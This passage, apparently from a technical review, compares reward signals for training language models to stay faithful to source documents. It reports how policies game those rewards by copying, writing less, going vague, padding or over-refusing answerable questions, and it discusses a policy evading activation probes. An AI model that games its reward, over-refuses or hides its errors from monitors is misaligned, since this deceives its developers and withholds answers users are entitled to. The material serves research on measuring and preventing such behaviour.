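Rewarding precision and detail without relevance gave the highest precision and the least useful answers. Chen and colleagues found that the model had filled them with true but irrelevant generalities. With the relevance term, precision was 1.6 points lower than when precision alone was rewarded, but the answers went from clearly losing the comparisons to modestly winning them. Weighting detail heavily brought the irrelevant facts back. No human raters checked these results, but the findings suggest that the reward has to include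 a measure of how well an answer addresses the question. Another option is to give credit for good writing only once an answer is faithful.

### When a refusal is the right answer

A refusal helps the reader when the source lacks the answer, but is a failure otherwise. The untrained models in *Copying Is Not Grounding* mostly refused for good reason, since the judge found that the passages did not answer 85.4% of the questions these models declined. ASC gives no credit for refusing, and the models trained with it answered most of those questions anyway. The passages supported nearly all of what the trained models wrote, with an error rate of 5.5%, but the judge usually preferred the refusal, and the trained models' answers won only 32.3% of the comparisons.

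This is a serious drawback because models already answer too often. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on pairs of contexts for the same question. One context contained the answer, and the other was nearly identical but lacked the key information. With its reasoning mode off, as in the ASC experiments, Qwen3.5-9B answered 32.1% of questions when the context was insufficient and refused only 5.6% when it was sufficient. Most of the other models also leaned towards answering. Sometimes they gave the correct answer from memory, which is factual but not faithful to the context.

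Training a model to refuse can make it refuse too often. When Zhang and colleagues added more unanswerable examples to GRPO training, their models gave fewer unsupported answers but also refused more answerable questions. If the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different datasets, the model could learn to recognise the dataset instead of checking whether the context was sufficient. Creating an answerable and an unanswerable version of the same question avoids this.

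The value of a refusal relative to an answer also matters. For short questions, Wang and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for a refusal. A policy that maximises this reward should guess whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being right. Even with this small reward for refusing, the models learned to refuse much faster than they learned to answer correctly.

The habit of refusing carried over to long answers, where a refusal counted as fully correct. On FactScore, which tests a model's own knowledge without a source, Qwen3-4B learned to refuse about 30% of the questions. The share of its responses without a false claim rose from 5% to 44%, so refusals may account for most of the gain. Refusing also depended on the prompt. In a separate run, only half of the training prompts told the model to admit when it did not know. Without this instruction in the test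 prompts, the model correctly refused none of the unanswerable questions.

A fixed reward for refusing is the same for easy and hard questions. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead sets the reward for each question according to how often the model answers it correctly before this stage of training. Ignoring a scaling factor, the reward for refusing is 0.1 on a question the model gets right 90% of the time and 0.8 on one it gets right 20% of the time. The method also lowers this reward when the refusal rate in a batch is above the expected rate and raises it when the rate is below. *FaithRL* (2026), a separate project from the method of the same name that rewards reasoning steps, also balances answering against refusing based on the model's initial ability.

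These rewards depend on whether the model is likely to be right. For a model that must rely on a supplied document, it matters more whether the document contains the answer. The ASC paper suggests combining ASC with a separate reward for well-founded refusals, but does not test this.

### When readers want brevity or quotation

The number of supported sentences is a poor measure of usefulness when the question is simple. Asked in ASQA what kind of series *Game of Thrones* is, Llama-3.2-3B trained with the KL penalty answered, "Game of Thrones is a fantasy series." With ASC, the same model wrote three sentences, which also covered the author's aims and the reception of the television version. Many readers would be happy with the first answer. On ASQA as a whole, the judge preferred this model's ASC answers to the KL policy's only 53.3% of the time, even though they contained twice as many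 supported authored sentences.

Quotation is easier to justify. A lawyer checking a contract or a doctor checking a dose may need the exact words, because a small change in wording can alter the meaning. A reader can also verify a quotation by searching for it in the source. For these reasons, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, train models to copy, with medicine as their main example. They start from the finding that models that copied more in RAGTruth hallucinated less, which is also what makes copying a shortcut.

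The method first has a language model write highly copied answers in three ways. One selects relevant sentences and puts them in order, another adds short links between them, and in the third a writer uses a reviewer's feedback to make a draft more copied, relevant and fluent. These answers and some ordinary ones are then filtered for support, copying, relevance and fluency, and a judge ranks those that remain. DPO then trains the model to prefer the best copied answer. The process used only 365 questions with their contexts.

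Long and colleagues tested the trained model on FaithEval, where a faithful model must answer from contexts that contradict well-known facts. Llama-3-8B chose the answer given in the context 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method, which used 18,000 training examples. The comparison somewhat favors their method because 241 of its 365 training questions came from FaithEval, though not from the part used for testing. Besides copying, the method relied on adding the correct final answer to the preferred response in the training data. Without this step, accuracy on another dataset fell close to the untrained model's.

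Strict copying makes text harder to read. With Mistral-7B, answers made only of reordered sentences had an average perplexity of 47.3 (lower means more fluent), compared with 21.0 for answers from the writer and reviewer and 18.8 for ordinary answers with citations. More copying does not always produce better answers. A competing method that copied 98.9% of its text included the expected answer in only 17.9% of its FaithEval responses, compared with 37.2% for the model trained by Long and colleagues, which copied 84.4%.

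The main difference from the copying that GRPO produced is that Long and colleagues reward copying only in answers that also address the question. When the reward is the share of supported sentences, any quotation gets full marks, however irrelevant. A developer who wants quotations still needs a reward for choosing relevant ones.

Training a model to copy from its context helped less on medical questions that experts had at first disagreed about. On questions whose answers the experts had readily agreed on, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 86.9% after the training, compared with 75.5% for the original model with a prompt to rely on the context. On the disputed questions, its accuracy was 51.3% after training and 48.9% with the prompt, and a newer Llama model did slightly worse after training than with the prompt. Long and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a passage that directly states the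 answer. They also warn that a model trained to copy will repeat a source's errors and biases word for word.

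## Entailment rewards compared with other signals

Instead of an entailment classifier, a developer could base the reward on human preferences, a general language model acting as a judge, questions answered from the source, a purpose-built reward model, or the internal activity of the model being trained. These signals differ in which errors they detect, the resources needed to score a sample, how precisely they locate an error, and how a policy can exploit them.

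Two experiments compare an entailment reward directly with another signal on the same task, one with human preferences and the other with an LLM judge. The evidence on other signals is indirect because it comes from tests of how well they detect errors, or from training runs without an entailment reward for comparison.

### Human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with people comparing pairs of outputs. A reward model learns to predict which output people prefer, and its score becomes the reward. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used this method to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. They repeatedly collected comparisons of its latest summaries and retrained the reward model on them.

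Roit and colleagues compared the published outputs of that policy with those of a T5 policy trained on their entailment reward. Both policies were trained on Reddit posts and then used to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles without further training.

| Test set | Reward | Entailed, per classifier (%) | Q² | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | Entailment | 99.4 | 77.6 | 26.6 |
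| Reddit posts | Human preferences | 94.6 | 74.2 | 37.1 |
| News articles | Entailment | 95.0 | 71.1 | 28.2 |
| News articles | Human preferences | 91.5 | 70.4 | 32.7 |

The same classifier supplied the entailment reward and the entailment scores, so the scores favour the entailment policy. On Q², which neither policy trained on, its lead shrinks from 4.8 points to 3.4 on Reddit and from 3.5 to 0.7 on news. The entailment policy also has 11 billion parameters, while the other has about six billion, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

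Length does not explain the gap in the classifier's scores, although the preference-trained policy's Reddit summaries were 40% longer than the entailment policy's and so had more chances to contain errors. If errors were equally likely at every token, lengthening the entailment policy's summaries by 40% would raise its rejection rate only from 0.6% to about 0.9%, far below the preference-trained policy's 5.4%.

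Roit and colleagues used only automatic measures in this comparison, so it doesn't establish which summaries readers would prefer. People who compare summaries can reward coverage, relevance and clarity, which entailment classifiers don't measure, but they can also miss an invented detail in a fluent sentence. Preferences are expensive to collect, and each new task needs its own set. Once a reward model has been trained on them, scoring costs little, but the model gives one number for the whole text, so it doesn't identify which sentence was at fault.

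### An LLM judge in place of the classifier

An LLM judge needs no training data, and it can follow instructions that a classifier cannot, such as to ignore plans and transitions. Nie and colleagues tested whether it also makes a better reward. They trained each of three small reasoning models twice with FaithRL, once with the support checker HHEM-2.1 scoring each reasoning sentence and once with the general model Qwen3-8B as the scorer. The table shows averages over five question-answering datasets.

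| Policy | Measure | Before training | Qwen3-8B as scorer | HHEM-2.1 as scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Faithful answers (%) | 66.2 | 76.4 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | F1 | 44.9 | 60.5 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Faithful answers (%) | 81.3 | 76.1 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | F1 | 60.2 | 62.1 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Faithful answers (%) | 90.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F1 | 69.3 | 67.4 | 73.7 |

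Using HHEM as the scorer led to more faithful answers than using Qwen3-8B in all 15 combinations of policy and dataset, and to a higher F1 in 12. Training with Qwen3-8B as the scorer made both Qwen3 policies less faithful than before. The evaluator, Qwen3-32B, belongs to the same family as Qwen3-8B, so any shared bias should have favored the policies trained with Qwen3-8B.

Nie and colleagues do not explain the difference, but a separate test suggests a reason. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on RAGTruth's annotated responses. On question answering, it flagged 88% of the answers that contained an error, but 63% of the answers it flagged had no marked error. If it over-flags single sentences to the same degree, most of its penalties could fall on supported sentences, and the policy would learn little about what to avoid.

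HHEM did better in a check against human labels. Master's students labelled the reasoning in 200 responses from the 1.5B model, sentence by sentence, and HHEM had a precision of 86% and a recall of 83%. (The published F1 of 83.6 is about a point lower than the F1 calculated from those two figures.) Nie and colleagues did not run the same check on Qwen3-8B. Their experiment is good evidence against using a small general model as the judge, but it doesn't show how a much stronger one would do.

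### Stronger judges and what they cost

The evidence on stronger judges comes from detection tests. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared general language models with trained support checkers on 12 datasets, where the task is to decide whether a document supports a claim. The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. One of the datasets contains answers to specialists' questions.

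| Checker | Kind | Average macro-F1 | Experts' questions | Cost of about 1,200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens, 8B | Support checker | 86.4 | 79.6 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | LLM judge | 86.1 | 82.6 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | LLM judge | 84.4 | 80.7 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 83.0 | 80.3 | $11.40 |
| MiniCheck, 7B | Support checker | 80.7 | 72.9 | not reported |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 76.1 | 68.3 | $7.30 |
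| AlignScore | Support checker | 75.6 | 75.0 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LLM judge | 56.3 | 49.8 | not reported |

General models improved a lot between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but FaithLens, a trained checker with eight billion parameters, matched the best of them. It was built from Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest judge in the table. The scores on experts' questions are also much better than the earlier results for MiniCheck and GPT-4. Part of that improvement comes from cleaner data, since about 16% of the examples in the original benchmark were ambiguous or mislabelled.

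The difference in cost matters more for a reward than for an evaluation. At the prices in the table, checking the 512 answers (2,560 sentences) from the earlier training step example would cost about $33 with GPT-5.2, $2.60 with DeepSeek and 20 cents with FaithLens. Over 1,000 steps, that comes to roughly $33,000, $2,600 and $200.

FaithLens also explains its verdicts. Si and colleagues first fine-tuned it on explanations from DeepSeek-V3.2, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and useful explanations. An explanation counted as useful if it led an untuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B to the right verdict. The explanations could help a developer see why a sentence lost its reward, but writing them makes FaithLens slower than a checker of the same size that outputs only a label. Si and colleagues tested FaithLens as a detector and did not train a policy on its verdicts.

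Many LLM judges split an answer into separate claims before checking them. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split the claims in their benchmark further, but no checker they tested gained more than half a point, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse. Splitting long answers is still useful in training because the reward can then count claims and penalise those that fail. It doesn't remove the pressure to say less, though. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that their claim-by-claim judge halved the number of claims per answer.

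A judge with access to web search, like the one Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, checks whether a claim is true rather than whether a source supports it. It can therefore be used without a source text, which an entailment classifier needs as its premise. For summaries, though, the two signals can conflict. A search-based judge would reward a model for adding Ambassador O'Malley's title and penalise one for faithfully repeating an article's mistake. Searching for every claim also uses the most resources of the options considered here, and it did not stop Chen and colleagues' policy from padding its answers with irrelevant facts.

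### Questions answered from the source

Question-answering metrics check a text one detail at a time. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced one called QAGS for news summaries. *Q²* (2021) applied the idea to dialogue in which the replies should rely on supplied text. Both follow the same basic steps:

1. Pick out names and key phrases in the generated text as candidate answers.
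2. Have a question-generation model write a question for each candidate.
3. Have a question-answering model answer each question from the source.
4. Compare those answers with the ones the generated text gives, and average the results.

QAGS compares answers by the words they share. Q² adds an NLI model, which can accept two answers that agree in meaning but differ in wording.

Suppose a summary reads "Operating profits fell for the second year in a row." One question might be "What fell?", and the article gives the same answer as the summary. Another might be "For how many years in a row have profits fallen?" The article does not mention two successive falls, so the answers differ, and the mismatch points to the words "second year". An entailment classifier would return one low score for the whole sentence.

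Roit and colleagues note that a question-answering metric, unlike their own entailment reward, would let training directly penalize the words behind a mismatched answer. This is the main attraction of using such a metric as a reward. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, also considers question-answering metrics easier to interpret than entailment scores.

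Gunasekara, Feigenblat and colleagues used question answering as a reward in 2021. According to Roit and colleagues, the method used one set of questions written from the generated summary, to find claims that disagreed with the reference summary, and another written from the reference, to test whether the generated summary covered its main points. The second set addresses a weakness of entailment rewards by penalizing summaries that leave out those points. But both sets depend on the reference, which may contain unsupported claims. Nan and colleagues (2021) tried a faster version that generates questions and answers together. It could have worked from the source alone, but they found that training was stable only when they also compared the output with the reference.

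A question-answering metric takes more computation than an entailment classifier because it has more steps. The classifier needs one pass over the source and the text. If a five-sentence answer contains 15 names and key phrases, the question-answering metric has to write 15 questions, answer each one once from the source and once from the text, and compare the results. That takes about 45 calls, or about 23,000 for the 512 answers in the training step above. Many of these calls also generate text token by token, which takes longer than producing a score.

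The extra work does not improve overall accuracy, since Q² and the ANLI-trained classifier scored almost the same on TRUE. A question-answering metric also cannot generate questions from a vague sentence with no names, numbers or key phrases. A policy trained on it might learn to exploit this by writing vaguely, though none of these papers reports that happening.

### A reward model that marks unsupported passages

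Yu and colleagues, at Huawei, built a reward model that lies between a classifier and a general judge. They used GRPO to fine-tune Qwen3-4B to read a source and a response, decide whether the response contained a hallucination, and list the exact passages that the source did not support. The reward was 1 for a wrong verdict in the right format and, for a correct verdict, 1 plus the overlap between the listed passages and those that RAGTruth's annotators had marked. The model also learned to predict which of two pieces of writing people would prefer.

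| Detector | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on verdicts and passages | 85.9 | 71.6 | 78.1 |
| Reward model trained on verdicts only | 82.7 | 72.7 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 60.9* | 80.7* | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.5 | 89.8 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o | 55.7 | 93.0 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.0 | 98.7 | 61.8 |

*The published precision and recall imply an F1 of about 69, so at least one of the three figures for this model is probably wrong.

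Training on passages barely improved the model's verdicts, but it helped the model locate errors, raising its overlap with the passages annotators marked from 44.4% to 50.4%. The general models flagged far more responses than the annotators did, while the trained model missed 28% of the responses with errors. A higher F1 therefore does not guarantee a better reward, because training a language model on that reward can amplify the errors the detector misses.

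Yu and colleagues then used this model to train policies. Their reward for faithfulness is 1 if the reward model marks no passage. Otherwise it is minus the share of the text that the marked passages make up. The full reward is

R = faithfulness reward + writing reward, with the writing reward counted only if no passage is marked

An answer with 10% of its text marked gets a reward of −0.1. Correcting half of the marked text raises the reward only to −0.05, while correcting all of it raises the reward to 1 and adds the writing reward. The policy therefore gains little from a partial correction, much as it would with an all-or-nothing reward. Training also makes little use of the error locations that the reward model marks, because GRPO gives every token in the answer the same advantage.

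The gate is meant to stop good writing from compensating for a fabrication. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each reward alone, with a plain average of the two, and with the gate. The hallucination rates are for summaries of 831 documents and for answers to questions that draw on several documents. The last two columns show scores on a benchmark that compares a model's responses with another model's.

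| Reward | Hallucinated summaries (%) | Hallucinated answers (%) | Creative writing | Hard general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 3.3 | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.7 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Writing only | 24.3 | 2.7 | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Average of both | 3.7 | 0.9 | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| Gated | 1.1 | 1.0 | 27.5 | 12.4 |

Rewarding only good writing more than tripled the hallucination rate in summaries, and responses grew longer throughout training. The writing score came from a model trained on human preferences, so human-preference rewards may carry the same risk. Rewarding only faithfulness had the opposite effect. Responses quickly became shorter, and both quality scores fell by about half.

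The gated version avoided most of this damage, but the gate may not be the only reason. Yu and colleagues also changed the mix of training prompts over time, from 95% creative writing at the start to 5% at the end. When they used the gate with a random mix instead, 4.1% of summaries contained hallucinations, no better than the 3.7% with the plain average. When they reversed the order, the rate was 9.6%.

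Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once and used the reward model to measure hallucination rates as well. On RAGTruth, that model missed 39% of the summaries that contained an error. Training is least likely to remove the kinds of errors it misses, so the true rates are probably higher. They did not train a policy with an ordinary entailment classifier, so the results don't show whether marking passages gives a better reward.

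### Signals from the model's own activations

A language model's internal activations can carry information about whether a statement is true, even if the model answers poorly when asked directly. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this information as a reward in *Features as Rewards*. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model. Each probe is a small network that predicts a single property from those activations.

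The method has four stages:

1. Gemma writes long answers to questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, picks out the factual claims and labels each as supported or hallucinated. Two probes learn to find the claims and to predict the labels.
2. When the probes flag a claim, the policy receives a separate prompt and chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it.
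3. Two further probes score the retraction or correction. Gemma's original version also grades whether it is readable and relevant, and the reward is the product of these scores.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the policy over 360 steps.

The trained model, running with the probes, hallucinated 58% less than the original. For each flagged claim, it wrote 32 possible retractions or corrections, and the probes selected the best. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer errors in its first draft. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 35 came from inserting them into the unfinished answer, which led the model to write the rest more carefully. The original model hallucinated about 31% less when it used the probes and inserted its own corrections. Most of the benefit therefore depends on keeping the probes running after training.

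Unlike most of the rewards described so far, this one did not teach the model to say less. The policy's answers contained an average of 63.6 factual claims before training and 63.4 after, or 59.1 with the corrections inserted. This is probably because the reward applied to the repair of a flagged claim, so the policy could not increase its reward by leaving claims out of its original answer. Overall quality also showed no difference when judged by Gemini, which chose the trained policy's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons.

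Probes are also cheap. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 steps, and they estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. In a separate test without training, they had the original Gemma write 256 possible repairs for each flagged claim. Using the probes to choose among them gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than asking Gemma to grade its own attempts.

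The policy could learn to change its activations so that the probes no longer detect its errors. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the activations of the frozen original model as it read the policy's text during training. They found no sign that the policy had learned to evade the probes, but they warn that longer training might change this. The probes also missed 44% of hallucinations in use, and the researchers measured the results with the same Gemini procedure that supplied the probes' training labels.

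The larger problem for a summariser is that these probes predict whether a claim is true, not whether the source supports it, so they can't be expected to flag the ambassador's title. A developer could train similar probes on labels for source support, but Prasad and colleagues did not test that.

### The same classifier without reinforcement learning

Developers can also use a good entailment classifier without making its score a reward. They can use it to filter the training data or to label the data with control phrases, although both were less effective for T5 than reinforcement learning with the same classifier. They can also use it to choose preference pairs for DPO, as in Ye and colleagues' method, which keeps only pairs on which two metrics agree. The remaining options leave the language model unchanged and apply the classifier during generation.

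Reranking, which Falke and colleagues tried in 2019, is the simplest of these methods and works even with a model that the developer can reach only through an API. It also limits how far a flawed classifier can shift the output. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight texts moves the output at most about 1.2 nats of KL divergence from the model's usual distribution, and choosing from 64 moves it at most about 3.2. Reinforcement learning can move it much further. However, the same limit also restricts improvements, and reranking cannot help if every candidate contains an error.

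Guided decoding intervenes before an error is complete. Ordinary entailment classifiers are built to judge whole sentences, so earlier methods had the model finish the text after each candidate token and scored the result. This is slow, and it can penalise a good beginning for an error that appears only in the added text. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) instead trained a classifier to judge unfinished text. They count a beginning as entailed if some sensible ending would produce a text that the source entails.

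To build training data, they located the first unsupported passage in each unfaithful summary. They labeled beginnings of the summary as entailed if they stopped before that passage and as not entailed if they included all of it. They used this data to train a one-billion-parameter classifier that had already been trained on ANLI and TrueTeacher. On unfinished sentences from RAGTruth, its F1 for detecting errors was 47.6, compared with 33.3 for MiniCheck. It was weakest in the first third of a sentence, with an F1 of 27.0, but the same classifier without the extra training scored only 4.9 there.

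During writing, the classifier scores the text so far with each likely next token added. If the probability of entailment p is below 0.5, the method changes the token's raw score:

new score = old score + λ · log(p ÷ (1 − p))

With λ at 1, a token with p = 0.4 becomes a third less likely relative to tokens that pass, and one with p = 0.1 becomes a ninth as likely. Tokens with p above 0.5 keep their scores, so the method gives no bonus for being safer than that. This removes one of the incentives that lead a trained policy to copy or to write very little.

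Harary and colleagues tested it on Llama models that summarised BBC articles from XSum. A larger checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, measured the share of supported sentences.

| Model | Supported sentences, unguided (%) | Supported sentences, guided (%) | Seconds per summary, unguided | Seconds per summary, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 66.7 | 74.8 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 76.2 | 82.4 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
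| Llama, 8 billion | 81.5 | 87.0 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

The guided 3B model was slightly more faithful than the unguided 8B model. It ran at about the same speed and used half the memory. GPT-4.1 also rated the guided summaries as more faithful at every size, and fluency hardly changed. The older method of completing each candidate text raised the 1B model's score to only 70.9% and took 114 seconds per summary.

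A classifier that can judge unfinished text might also improve reinforcement learning. If its score fell from 0.9 to 0.2 when the policy wrote "second year", training could apply the penalty to those words without a critic to find them. Harary and colleagues suggest using the classifier for token-level rewards but have not tried it. Its low accuracy early in sentences would be a problem, since false alarms would penalise harmless openings.

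Search uses still more computation per answer. *Self-Correcting RAG* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores several continuations of an answer, scores where they lead and returns to the most promising ones. The model can also retrieve more documents during the search. An NLI model compares each sentence of the answer with several pieces of evidence. For each piece, the entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities are combined in a weighted sum, with a large negative weight on contradiction, and the highest sum is the sentence's score.

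Keeping only the highest score across passages weakens that penalty. Suppose the weights are 1 for entailment, −0.5 for neutral and −2 for contradiction, and one passage contradicts a sentence while four others don't mention its subject. The sentence scores −0.5, the same as if all five passages were neutral. It scores −2 only if every passage contradicts it.

Adding the search to a standard system with Qwen2.5-7B reduced the average contradiction rate across six sets of questions from 0.15 to 0.06. The NLI model that guided the search also measured that rate, so the figure is not independent. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 25.8% to 31.2%, which is better evidence of a real improvement, though some of the gain may come from the additional retrieval. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the search is too slow for uses that need an immediate response.

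These methods are often enough when a developer has few texts to produce, cannot retrain the model, or expects to replace the classifier soon. Guided decoding, however, requires access to the model's token scores, which many commercial APIs don't provide. Training makes more sense when the volume is high, because it is done only once. FaithRL took 29 GPU-hours to train Qwen3-1.7B, while guided decoding added about two to three seconds to each XSum summary. At those rates, the added time would reach 29 GPU-hours after roughly 34,000 to 55,000 summaries. The hardware, models and tasks differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

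None of these papers compares guided decoding or search with a policy trained on the same classifier. A developer can try reranking first, since it needs no training and tests whether the texts the classifier scores highest are more faithful.

The table summarises the options. "Direct" means that researchers have compared the signal with an entailment reward on the same task.

| Signal | What it detects | Cost per sample | Finest credit | Main way to exploit it | Evidence |
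|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | Claims the source does not support | Low | Sentence | Copying, short or empty text | Baseline |
| Human-preference model | What raters like, including relevance and style | Low, after costly data collection | Whole text | Longer, more polished text | Direct |
| LLM judge | Unsupported claims, and anything else in its prompt | Medium to high | Claim or sentence | Making fewer claims | Direct for Qwen3-8B, otherwise indirect |
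| LLM judge with web search | False claims | Very high | Claim | True but irrelevant facts | Indirect |
| Question answering | Names and details that differ from the source | High | Phrase | Vague wording (likely, not observed) | Indirect |
| Reward model that marks passages | Unsupported passages, and poor writing | Medium | Passage, though HARPO scores whole answers | Errors it misses, short answers | Indirect |
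| Activation probes | Claims the model's activations suggest are false | Low, after costly labelling | Claim | Hiding errors from the probes (not observed) | Indirect |
| Classifier used while writing | Claims the source does not support | Low to very high, for every text produced | Token | The classifier's mistakes, without training to amplify them | Indirect |

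## Checking whether the trained model is better

Whatever signal supplies the reward, a high score at the end of training does not establish that the model has improved. Training makes high-scoring texts more likely, so the average score rises if training works at all, even if the score measures nothing useful. For the best policy under a KL penalty, which weights each of the anchor's texts by exp(reward ÷ β), this follows from the mathematics. Its average reward on a prompt obeys

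d(average reward) / d(1/β) = variance of the reward

Weakening the penalty raises the average reward whenever the scores differ, because the rate of increase is a variance, which is never negative. Suppose a useless classifier gives a score of 1 to outputs that make up half of the anchor's probability and 0 to the rest, for reasons unrelated to support. At β = 0.5, the best policy makes the outputs that score 1 e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the rest. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.88, but the text is no more faithful.

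Real classifiers measure support, so part of the rise in reward usually reflects better support, but you can't tell how much from the score. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, the average reward over the 20 settings was 83.5 before training, 92.7 after training with a KL penalty and 90.6 with ASC. Going by the reward, one would have chosen the KL policy, but its answers covered only 42.0% of the content of the reference answers, down from 45.0% before training, while the ASC policy's covered 46.8%.

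### Choosing held-out checkers

A second classifier trained on the same data is a poor check on the first, because it has learned from the same labelling errors and has the same gaps. Classifiers with different names can still share training data. MiniCheck, for example, was trained partly on ANLI, so it is not fully independent of a reward model trained on ANLI. The low hallucination rates in *HARPO* are even weaker evidence, because they were measured with the reward model.

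A developer should therefore use at least two held-out checkers that differ from the reward in both training data and design, such as a support checker and an LLM judge from another model family. The ASC results are more convincing because both the Gemma judge and AlignScore showed an improvement. AlignScore accepted more of the trained models' own sentences in 19 of the 20 settings.

The held-out checkers need testing too. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) inserted one, two or three errors into reference summaries and tested whether each metric's score fell as the errors increased. On XSum, ROUGE-1 failed because errors that did not involve names or other entities raised its score from 10.6 to 10.9. FEQA, a question-answering metric, passed, with entity errors lowering its score from 27.9 to 15.8. But on 250 real model summaries of XSum articles, FEQA's scores had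 almost no correlation with the errors that annotators found. Inserted errors can expose a bad checker, but showing that a checker is good requires human labels on the policy's own output.

### What to measure

The developer needs to take several measurements on the same prompts before and after training, because no single measurement covers all the ways a policy can earn its reward.

| Measurement | Exploit it reveals |
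|---|---|
| Unsupported claims, according to each held-out checker | Mistakes specific to the training classifier |
| Supported claims per answer | Saying less |
| Share of copied sentences | Copying |
| Length | Short answers or padding |
| Names, dates and quantities per answer | Vague wording |
| Refusals when the source contains the answer | Refusing to avoid risk |
| Refusals when it does not | Answering regardless |
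| Task accuracy, or share of key facts covered | Supported but irrelevant text |

The developer should record unsupported claims both as a share and as a count per answer, because padding an answer lowers the share without removing any errors. With ASC, the number of unsupported authored sentences per answer fell in 16 of the 20 settings, so longer answers do not explain most of the improvement.

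Specific details need a separate count from length because a vague answer can be as long as a precise one. When the policy changed "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth", it removed a fact but barely shortened the answer. A program can count numbers and dates, and comparing the missing ones with the source can show whether they were correct.

The two refusal rates are informative only together. If both rise by the same amount, the model has become more reluctant to answer but no better at recognising when the source is insufficient.

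An LLM judge can also compare whole answers, with some precautions. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, two judges from different model families compared each pair of answers in both orders, so that a preference for the first position would cancel out. The researchers settled the judges' instructions using only the untrained models' answers, and checked that the instructions favoured neither copied text nor padding.

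The developer should set the acceptable limits before training, when there is no result to defend, and measure several checkpoints. Most of the rise in Qwen3.5-9B's copying under plain GRPO came in the first half of training, so an earlier checkpoint may be better than the last. But choosing the checkpoint that a held-out checker scores highest also selects for that checker's mistakes. For the final comparison, the developer should reserve one checker and a set of prompts that were not used to make any choice.

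### Public tests

FACTS Grounding tests whether a model can answer a request using only a supplied document. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced it with 1,719 examples on subjects such as finance, medicine and law. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long, and the requests call for long answers, summaries or rewriting.

The benchmark counts an answer as accurate only if every claim that needs support has it. Its score is the share of answers judged accurate, averaged across the judges. The original version, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. The second version, presented by Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

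The judges also decide whether each answer addresses the request, and the benchmark counts evasive answers as inaccurate. In one example, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies only that the company faced challenges. The financial report supports this, but the reply gives none of the reasons. Suppose one judge finds 80% of a model's answers supported and the other finds 70%, for an average of 75%. If both also find that 5% of the answers are supported but evasive, the score drops to 70%.

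The judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 answers that people had rated. The precision and recall they published correspond to the following counts.

| Judge | Unsupported answers detected (of 68) | Supported answers wrongly rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |

If these error rates held for every model, a model whose answers were all supported would score about 78%, and raising the share of supported answers by ten points would raise the score by less than four points. The rates probably vary between models, but small score differences on this benchmark still mean little.

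In the results from December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9%, GPT-5 at 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. Claude 4.5 Opus had 62.1% and GPT-5.1 had 50.0%. Most margins of error were about two points. Newer models did not always do better, and the two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, came second and third. Using judges from two companies reduces the effect of models favouring their own output but does not remove it. All of these models had successors by late 2026, so the scores are a historical reference point. A developer will learn more by running the starting model and the trained model on the public examples with the same judges.

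RAGTruth's human labels cover responses from a fixed set of older models, so a developer can use them to measure how well a checker finds errors, but not how faithful a new policy is. The developer can still test a new policy on RAGTruth's questions and passages, but the new answers need new labels.

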